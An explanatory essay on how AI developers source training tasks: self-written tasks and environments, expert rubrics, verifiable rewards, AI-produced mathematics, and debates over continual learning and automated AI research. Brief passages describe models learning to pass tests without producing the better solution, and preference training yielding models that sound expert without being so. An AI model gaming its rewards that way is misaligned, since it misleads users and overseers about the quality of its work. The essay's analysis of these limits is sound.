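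Developers use some of that compute to have models practise tasks that experts write. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning. If a lawyer writes a task and a model attempts it hundreds of times, the lawyer's fee counts as spending on data and the attempts count as spending on compute. A developer can therefore reduce data's share of its spending without buying less data, by having the model attempt each task more often.

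## How far training can go without paid experts

Developers would need far fewer paid experts if models could write their own tasks. Researchers have tested this by removing human contributions from training one at a time, first the worked answers, then the questions, and later the hand-built environments. This has gone well in programming, mathematics and a growing range of office work. It is much harder where only a professional can tell whether the work is good.

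### Removing the answers, then the questions

In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without demonstrations, but it still practised largely on questions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo and colleagues, lists about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and at least 17,000 coding problems. Much of this material already existed, so DeepSeek didn't have to commission it. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct.

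Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written questions. They gave one model two roles, setter and solver. The setter writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that adds the three largest numbers in a list would turn the input 4, 9, 1, 7 into 20. The solver might have to predict that output, find a list that produces 20, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. In each case the computer can check the answer by running code.

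The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on $s$, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{setter}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter earns 0.875 for a question that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and nothing for one that the solver always or never gets right. It therefore learns to write questions that are hard for the solver but not impossible, which developers otherwise pay people to write. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

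They used this method on seven-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and tested the resulting models on human-written problems. The table compares the best of these models with others built from the same family but trained on curated examples.

| Model | Curated training examples | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
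| Absolute Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The Absolute Zero model has the best overall average because it is good at both subjects. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human questions beat it. Training on human questions also worked better for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 4.5 points from it and 3.2 from Absolute Zero.

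Qwen2.5 had already learned from human-written code and mathematics in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also chose the programming language and devised the three kinds of question.

Self-play, in which a model learns from problems it sets itself, collapses unless something filters the examples and something outside the model anchors the reward, according to a study cited in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). In Absolute Zero, running the code both filters the examples and anchors the reward. A model asked for diverse tasks also tends to produce a few familiar kinds, according to *Tool-R0* (2026), so the researchers specify the subject of each task and how many tools it should involve.

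In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) remove even human text from pretraining. One model writes programs that generate data, and a second model learns to predict that data. With more computing, the second model steadily improves at predicting natural data, although it never trained on any. This is a proof of concept, and a model that predicts natural data better is still far from being able to draft a contract.

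### Tasks and environments that models build

An office task needs files and software as well as a question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks. The agent collects data on a subject such as travel, puts it in a database and writes tools for searching it. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and another program that checks the solution. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and repeats the process. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

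In one task, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for meals and tickets on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Finding an itinerary that meets all these conditions is hard, but a program can easily check whether one does.

The model solved 12% of a sample of 50 tasks it had written, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. Training on these tasks alone improved a DeepSeek model on three outside tests of tool use, but training only on coding and search did not. A model can therefore write tasks that are useful for training even if it usually fails them. DeepSeek still relied on people's work for coding, taking 24,667 tasks from bugs and fixes that programmers had recorded on GitHub.

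A model eventually learns all it can from any fixed set of environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training one model both to design environments and to act in them. The designer attaches a hint to each environment and is rewarded by how much the hint raises the model's score. If the model scores 0.2 without the hint and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.6. The designer gets no reward for an environment that is impossible, since the hint doesn't help, or easy, since the model doesn't need it.

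At 30 billion parameters, this model beat the best method with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. The rival methods included one with 400 environments that researchers built by hand. But the designer needed documents from a pretraining corpus to work well. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain that without such material, a model can't pose challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

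Software alone can sometimes supply the training tasks. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains data-analysis models on exercises that come directly from a database, with no description written by a person or a model. This improved the models more than having the model write its own tasks for the same databases. However, these exercises are a warm-up, and the models then train on a smaller number of human-annotated tasks.

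*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies automatic task-building to professional work on a much larger scale, with 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Models use descriptions of occupations, documented skills and real professional documents to invent an assignment, then find or write the files it requires. Another model tries the task and reports missing or contradictory information, and a further model fixes these problems. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, buying that many would cost $23 million to $225 million.

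The Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed the tasks, and smaller models learned to imitate it. Zeng and colleagues tested the smaller models on GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's test of professional work run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An AI judge compares models' work, and each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess. One model with 35 billion parameters rose from 879 to 1565. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would prefer its work to the original version's about 98% of the time.

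Most of that improvement came from the first 5,000 tasks, which added 447 points, while the last 35,000 added only 13. At that stage, the choice of teacher mattered far more than the number of tasks. With 30,000 tasks, replacing GLM-5.3 with a weaker model lowered the rating by 235 points. Adding more tasks of the same kind evidently helps only up to a point, even when they cost little to make.

DeepSeek, a leading developer, now trains this way too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains in post-training to better synthetic data and environments, since the training methods were standard. DeepSeek also trains the model to write tasks, rewarding it when they are difficult and free of serious flaws, but calls this ability "far from perfect". Artificial Analysis rates the model 1600 on GDPval-AA, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1588. The model's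 pretraining was also new, so the synthetic tasks alone don't explain that rating.

People still supply much of the raw material. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and voluntarily share records of that work. The company then builds imitations of the tools in those records and recreates situations in which the model failed. Its coding tasks come from similar records and from popular GitHub projects. DeepSeek can do this without a vendor hiring professionals to invent tasks, but it needs professionals who use the model at work. A developer may have many programmers on its own staff but far fewer doctors.

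### Work that a program can't check

Automatic task-building has made the most progress on work that programs can check, for example by running code, testing an itinerary against a budget or comparing a database with the state it should be in. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a significant share of the methods for turning existing tasks into environments deal with coding.

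Even in coding, tests check only part of what makes a solution good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Training a model only to pass the tests doesn't reward it for producing the better solutions.

*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts language tasks with board games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without human training data, because the rules determine who wins. No such rules determine whether a legal brief is persuasive or whether a doctor has explained a diagnosis well.

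A model can act as the judge in such cases, with some success. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained on synthetic tasks built from branching sets of criteria. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, approached or beat closed commercial agents on eight tests. But as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out, rewards from a judge are only as good as the judge. If the judge can't tell a sound legal argument from a merely plausible one, its rewards will do little to teach the model the difference.

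Some researchers try to train models without a judge to score their answers. *G-Zero* (2026) describes methods that reward a model when its reasoning makes a reference answer more probable, but someone or something still has to write that answer. A more practical compromise is to use experts sparingly. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for semiconductor engineering, experts reviewed real work scenarios, and an automated process turned these into environments and tasks.

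The range of work that can be checked has also grown. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but by the end of 2025 it had a reward method for them, which it used to train a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2. The variant revised its proofs until it found no errors in them or reached its revision limit. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

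### Whether experts hold a model to their own level

A developer might hire a good lawyer to improve a model that already drafts contracts well. If the lawyer writes an answer for the model to copy, training makes that answer more probable and the alternatives, including any better ones, less probable. This limits the model to roughly the lawyer's ability. Guo and colleagues say that human reasoning examples limit models in the same way.

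The ceiling is only approximate because a model learns from many people. If experts make different mistakes, their most common answer can be better than a typical expert's. Using a model's most common answer across several attempts has a similar effect. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The evidence from actual training is suggestive. Zeng and colleagues trained three models to imitate GLM-5.3, and all three scored below it on all four tests. The imitators are probably much smaller than GLM-5.3, which could explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1, whose training included human-style examples, did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) but much better in programming contests.

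A model trained with a rubric can earn full marks with an answer that the lawyer who wrote it couldn't have produced, and it can learn to meet every criterion every time, which few professionals manage. But the lawyer's ability to recognise good work and describe it in advance limits what the model can learn.

The hypothetical lawyer found two serious problems in the software contract, so the rubric gives a model no extra points for finding a third. If the lawyer had wrongly judged the clause containing the third problem harmless, a model that flagged it would lose the three points for leaving harmless clauses alone. Its reward would drop from 1 to 0.85, and training would teach it not to flag a serious problem.

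Silver and Sutton object more generally to rewards based on human prejudgement, meaning a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. They argue that a model trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They accept rewards based on people's reports of what happened, such as whether a cake tasted good. Someone who has only read the recipe is predicting how the cake will taste, and a model trained on such predictions learns to produce recipes that sound good, whether or not the cakes taste good.

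The usual reply is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The lawyer who missed the third problem might recognize it immediately in the model's answer. Experts who read a model's best attempts and revise their rubrics could therefore keep raising the level a model can reach, though this would take more of their time. This works well when an answer contains the evidence for its own correctness, as a quoted clause does, but badly when a wrong answer is as convincing as a right one. Training on experts' preferences has already produced models that sounded more expert without being so.

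A mechanical check makes the expert's opinion of the answer irrelevant, but a check against an answer key still requires someone to know the right answer first. The model can reach that answer by a method the expert would never have considered. However, it can't earn a reward for solving a problem that nobody has solved, and it would be penalised for a correct answer if the key were wrong.

Other programs test the answer itself, for example by checking that an itinerary stays within budget or that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Nobody needs to know a solution beforehand, so the expert only has to pose the problem and correctly state what counts as a solution. Training is still limited by the model's ability, because there is nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds.

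These limits all apply to what training rewards directly, but a model that becomes good enough at solved problems may be able to solve new ones. This is easiest to see in mathematics.

### Problems that no expert had solved

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). No contractor could have sold OpenAI a demonstration of this proof or a rubric for it, because nobody had found the proof before the model did.

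On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

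Mathematics suits this kind of work because its results can be checked thoroughly. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

OpenAI's releases that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. It is hard to see how a model that could only imitate its teachers would have produced one.

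Training on human work evidently doesn't limit a model to what people have already done. But these results don't show how much the models depended on paid mathematicians, and little is public about the human data used to train them.

DePue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics largely to deliberate data collection, and he explains Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity the same way. He believes much of the visible progress over the previous year came from dedicated research teams gathering high-quality text, custom tasks and environments. He wrote this before the October manuscripts appeared, and he gives no figures for how much data OpenAI collected or what it cost. He also argues for spending more on data, so he has a reason to favor this explanation.

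OpenAI may not have needed to buy an unusual amount. Barber and Denain report that mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce, since they need an answer that a program can verify but no elaborate software. In early 2026, one of their interviewees thought the market for these tasks might be shrinking. Another said that mathematics tasks improve a model's other abilities less than some other tasks do.

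DePue would presumably reply that easy questions are no longer useful. He writes that developers are running out of hard tasks online and already get a large fraction of their hard tasks from human experts. R1-Zero made much progress on exam and competition questions, but the problems in OpenAI's manuscripts are far harder. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI paid for a modest number of very difficult problems and spent most of its money on computing.

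Mathematicians also helped without payment from developers, by publishing their work. A commenter on DePue's essay points out that the progress on unit distances relied on an abundant digitised literature, whereas data is sparse for predicting what happens inside a living cell. A model can't make up for missing measurements by practising on problems it sets itself.

### Law, medicine and finance

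DePue thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally complete training data for them. The best scores so far are 27.4% on the legal test from Mercor and Harvey, 64.5% on HealthBench Professional and 84.2% on APEX-Agents. These tests differ too much in difficulty and grading to show which profession the models are best at.

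The steep rise in APEX-Agents scores during 2026 gives DePue some support, because it shows that models can learn professional work with current methods. Better tasks, stronger base models and more computing power could all have contributed to the rise, and the scores don't show how much each did.

These tests also couldn't detect the professional equivalent of the unit distance proof, because a perfect score means only that the model did everything the experts listed. A legal memo better than any lawyer could write would get the same score as one that merely met every criterion.

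More expert data of the same kind wouldn't change this, because the field would still lack a check that doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. Finance comes closest to having one, since much of the work ends in a number that follows from the inputs, like the 29.79% return in Mercor's sample task, although there is no formula for whether the purchase was wise.

A patient's recovery is a real consequence of the kind Silver and Sutton want models to learn from. But recovery may take months and depend on many things besides the model's advice, and a model can't try hundreds of treatments on the same patient. Court rulings are slow too, and each one is itself a lawyer's judgement.

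## Whether buying expertise shows that models cannot learn on the job

A newly hired lawyer learns what a firm wants by doing its work and taking corrections. Developers buy thousands of practice tasks before a model drafts anything for a client. Two writers have inferred from such purchases that models can't learn on the job, which means picking up new skills during use, without a training run built for the purpose. (Researchers also call this continual learning.)

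### The argument in four steps

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to training data that developers aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

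Experts supply part of this data. Millidge compares buying it to building the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers coded specialists' rules. Developers now collect specialists' worked examples and train models to imitate them. He reasons that if models need this much help, they still lack "the critical core of learning" that a general intelligence must have. He says this made him only slightly more inclined to expect general intelligence later, and admits that he offers no detailed evidence.

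The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote about environments with Kourabi) turned the point into a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to train them on Excel and web browsers in advance, or they won't, and then artificial general intelligence isn't close. By that he means something like a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument has four steps:

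1. A learner like a human would not need advance training in each skill.
2. Developers pay to train skills one by one.
3. So their models do not learn as humans do.
4. General intelligence requires that kind of learning, so it is not imminent.

Vendors' sales support step 2. Step 3 is also true of current models, but it can be established without sales figures. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that whatever the model works out during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. The purchases would matter more if they showed that this weakness is deep and likely to last. Whether they show this depends on step 1.

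Patel expected partial progress on continual learning within a year or so, and human-level ability to take another five to ten years.

### How much more data models need

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. Patel's 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares people and models on this measure. If a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, then by the age of 18 the total is

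$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words}$$

Patel rounds this to 200 million and puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the gap close to a millionfold, which is the high end of his range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as much as the person gets, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. At two bits per letter, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. Evolution could have fit a good way of learning into a genome that size, but not all the learned connections in a brain.

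Another objection is that people also learn by seeing, touching and moving. Patel accepts that counting the senses might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but answers that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. This reply is weaker, because a blind person still has touch, hearing and years of handling objects. If all sensory input counts, the gap could shrink to a factor of a few hundred, which is still large.

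A third possibility is that models are simply too small, since larger ones learn more from the same data. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$E$ is the part of the error that no model can remove, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. When a developer divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term. The last term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of

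$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. By this formula, increasing model size alone can't close a gap of thousands or more, though a different kind of model might.

Most of this concerns pretraining, but developers use expert data mainly in later stages. Patel's more relevant point is that models still learn slowly after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but Patel says a model needs at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics for each new skill.

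In Surge's experiment with its simulated shop, GLM 4.6 made 16,000 attempts at customer-support tasks, and its success rate on new tasks rose by only about 11 percentage points. At ten minutes per attempt, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to make that many attempts, and most people would surely improve more.

### Skills that every copy can share

Poor sample efficiency supports step 3 but doesn't fix the problem with step 1. A developer whose model learned as well as a person would probably still teach it Excel before selling it, because otherwise every customer's copy would have to learn Excel separately.

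The saving depends on how many people need the skill. The earlier illustrative budget for one environment and 1,000 tasks was $3.7 million. At that price, a skill costs $3.70 per use if customers use it a million times, but $740 per use if one laboratory uses it 5,000 times.

Patel agrees that it makes sense to train models in advance on common tools, but he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the laboratory would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares slides and another for the next small task, while a human employee learns both tasks without such pipelines.

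This is a good argument about jobs, but it makes the purchases weaker evidence that models cannot learn at work. The work Patel finds in vendors' job listings includes polishing Word documents, drafting securities filings and writing market research. Many employers need these skills, so training a model in them once would be worthwhile even if it could learn them on its own. Purchases of data on how one particular laboratory prepares its slides would be stronger evidence.

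Patel concedes even more in the 2026 essay, writing that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. The remaining question is whether models can learn workplace-specific skills, and the evidence on that comes from observing models at work.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues that notes can't make up for a model's inability to learn on the job. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves written advice for the next, but nobody plays well on the first attempt, however long the line gets. Models that pass text files from one session to the next are in a similar position.

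The analogy fits skills that people can't put into words, such as recognising a macrophage, but it fits less well when the missing knowledge is something like how a client likes its invoices laid out. A model can take in hundreds of pages at the start of a session, so how well the analogy fits depends on how much of a job someone could write down, which surely varies a great deal between jobs.

### Whether many tasks add up to a general skill

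Developers didn't have to buy separate pretraining data for grammar, geography and etiquette, because models learned all three from the same broad text. Practice on enough different tasks might likewise produce a general ability to handle unfamiliar work. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes agents that enter a new situation, work things out as they go and keep notes. If training produced such agents, learning within a session would provide much of what Patel wants from learning on the job.

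Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended a similar view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He argued that reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same way as pretraining. They also discussed why training on specific tasks might lead to general ability. If it does, step 1 is misleading in another way, because developers might have to train hundreds of skills to produce a general learner, even though the finished learner might not need separate training in each skill.

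Patel had already questioned the comparison with pretraining. He wrote that researchers could predict the gains from pretraining over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that nobody had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's charts, that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

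Some learning does transfer, though. Practice in Surge's shop made GLM 4.6 better at unrelated office tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Millidge said that reinforcement learning already produces generalisation in practice. He thought progress could still disappoint if models excelled at everything people turn into a test or an environment but remained poor at real work. He considered this unlikely, a more hopeful view than his 2025 essay suggests.

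If models are generalising better, the number of expert tasks needed to teach each new skill should be falling. Developers haven't published that number, and total spending is a poor substitute because it could rise even if each skill needed fewer tasks, as long as developers added skills fast enough.

### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

Some people who expect rapid progress accept that current models learn inefficiently but think this hardly matters. In their view, developers need to make models very good at AI research, and those models can then find a better way to learn.

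In December 2025 Patel compared this plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century. He also thought developers' behaviour counted against the plan, because an automated researcher has no need for a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. (A developer might want that skill anyway, for customers who will pay for slides in the meantime.)

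The same reader answers that automated researchers would only have to speed up the usual research process, with no special talent for this problem. If efficient learning is ten years away at today's pace and research becomes five times faster, it would be two years away.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, made a fuller case to Patel in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He argued that AI research suits reinforcement learning because a program can check so much of it. A developer can ask a model to train a small model on eight chips, then score the result. Partial progress is also visible. A researcher trying to halve the time of a training run can tell when a change gets part of the way there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. Improvements to training also usually work in combination.

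Patel wasn't wholly convinced. He pointed out that some of the most useful ideas in AI, such as the scaling laws behind the formula above, take much longer to check than a speedup in training. He also asked why the field hadn't moved faster already if research benefits so much from intelligence. Greenblatt blamed bugs and the shortage of compute for experiments, and said that many ideas in AI are shallow compared with those in mathematics. He expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031.

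Patel had long believed that expert data underlies most AI progress and would hold back any sudden acceleration, but after the debate he wrote that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case. If Greenblatt is right, models that can't learn on the job could soon build models that can, so step 4 of Patel's argument would fail even if the first three steps were true.

### Thousands of copies learning one job

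A developer can also run many copies of a model and train it on what all of them experience. Suppose a person needs $T$ days to learn a job, a model needs $k$ times as much experience, and $n$ copies gather it at the same time. Leaving out the time for training itself, the model needs

$$t = \frac{kT}{n}$$

days. The comment on Patel's essay suggests that a model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and have tens of thousands of copies at work. For a job that takes a person 100 days to learn, 20,000 copies would gather enough experience in five days. If the model needed 100,000 times as much data, they would take 500 days. The copies learn faster than a person only if they outnumber the factor $k$.

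In the comment's version, the copies also run the process. They notice that they lack a skill, either from their own failures or from talking to customers, and then build environments to practise it.

The formula assumes that every copy's experience is equally useful, which Patel doubts. He wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. Some experience is also too rare for many copies to gather in parallel, such as winning a war, the comment's own example.

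Pooling experience across copies of a model doesn't help much with the biologist's slides either. One laboratory will never have 20,000 copies examining its slides, and what copies learn elsewhere may not apply there. Collective learning works best for skills that many workplaces share, which are also the skills developers can most easily buy in advance.

Customers may also object. A reader of DePue's essay on data expects most large companies with valuable data to insist that developers keep none of it. Patel thinks developers will offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. He also notes that combining what many separately trained copies have learned could be harder than updating a single copy.

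He still expects agents that learn on the job and share what they learn to be the main source of improvement once general intelligence exists.

### Automating work without general learning

DePue agrees that models learn inefficiently but draws almost the opposite conclusion about the economy. He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning, with modest improvements and more compute, are enough for most economically valuable tasks. In his view, developers still need data on every application, routine, and unusual case. He compares this to chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence but computers mastered without it.

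On this view, most knowledge work could be automated one skill at a time even if steps 1 to 3 are all correct. DePue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. That is about 14 times his estimate of current spending, so annual spending would have to nearly double every year.

He also doubts that a better learner would end the need to buy data. Much of what people know at work exists only in their heads or inside organisations, and no method can learn from data that nobody has recorded. That is true, but a model that learned on the job could pick up such knowledge in the workplace, as new employees do. The reader who raised companies' privacy demands proposes that the model do this inside the customer's own systems, so that the developer would never receive the data.

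DePue and Patel disagree most clearly about what a job consists of. Patel says a typical day includes a hundred small things that require judgement and local knowledge, and that the mix changes from day to day, so no fixed list of skills can cover even a single job. DePue thinks a list can cover a job if it is long enough. He adds that the last entries may be the most valuable, because a dataset that takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it can justify a very high price.

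By his 2026 essay, Patel had moved some way towards DePue's view. He wrote that developers' revenue shows how much value lies in common tasks, and that how far this goes is more a question about jobs than about AI. He gave software engineering as an example of a job full of unfamiliar problems, and was willing to bet that demand for human engineers would be higher in 2028. Both positions allow a great deal of automation without learning on the job, but they differ over whether that automation reaches whole occupations.

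### Patel's change of mind

On 13 November 2026, Patel said that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years off, and that they would then make so much progress in a single year that systems matching the best experts in every field would soon follow.

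The first of his two main kinds of evidence is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

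The other is mathematics, where in about three years AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel grants that models are much better at settling well-defined questions than at inventing new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers care whether a method works and don't need a deep explanation of why.

This reverses his answer about automated researchers. In 2025 he thought a system would need something like a child's ability to learn before it could discover a better way of learning. Because of the mathematics results, he now thinks a system can make major discoveries while lacking abilities that seem basic in people.

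In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he still maintains that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he expects narrow progress in AI research to supply the missing general abilities. The new argument therefore outweighs the old one in his forecast, and he has given up only step 4.

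Others doubt that final jump. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, which will make experiments much easier. But he argues that this won't make the models dramatically different in nature. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports on a late November debate between Ege Erdil of Mechanize and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more capable than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

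One objection to Patel's new view again concerns the need for expert data. Cindy Wu wrote that improving a model requires a good measure of what is being improved, and that most of the work is creating the data and environments for that measure. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He added that improvements in data seem to come from machine-learning researchers with no other specialty.

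His evidence for this is an experiment much like one Millidge proposed in 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how Patel's team trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the newer collections drew on the same archive of web pages, and much of the improvement came from better filtering. An automated researcher could plausibly improve the filtering by trying one filter after another and measuring the results.

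The experiment supports Millidge's claim that data drives much of AI progress, at least for small models in pretraining. The team tested no expert data, so the experiment doesn't support his inference from what developers pay experts, or answer Patel's question about whether automated researchers could do without doctors and lawyers. Automated researchers can test a web filter overnight, but a rubric for medical advice is harder to check without someone who knows medicine.

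## What spending can reveal about developers' expectations

Patel argues that because developers pay for thousands of expert-written tasks, they presumably believe their models will keep needing such tasks. But a company can spend heavily on something it expects to stop buying in two years, or only suspects will help.

The contracts commit developers to very little. Barber and Denain found that contracts for environments and tasks are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A developer that signs up for three months only has to believe that the next batch will be useful. It doesn't need a view about 2030, as it would if it were planning data centres years ahead.

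### Skills that customers want now

The simplest explanation for this spending is that developers have products to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025. A company growing that fast gains a lot from a model that handles spreadsheets well this year, even if it expects next year's model to learn spreadsheets unaided.

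Developers' choices fit this explanation. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The main areas of growth were coding and routine office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Developers who only wanted to build a general learner would have less reason to favour expense reports over, say, unfamiliar video games.

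Amodei gives a different reason for Anthropic's purchases. He told Patel that the company wants a broad enough range of tasks for the model to generalise, as happened with pretraining, and isn't building environments to teach every possible skill. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages. Amodei recalls that when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, though that exact problem wasn't in its training data.

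If Amodei is right, Anthropic buys data on many skills partly so that it won't need to buy data on every skill. Patel infers nearly the opposite expectation. Amodei has an interest in his own account, since a general model is worth more to investors than a collection of skills. He also spoke only for Anthropic, and other developers may have other reasons. But he runs one of the largest buyers, and he concedes that models need far more data than people do, which he calls a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

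### Keeping up with rivals

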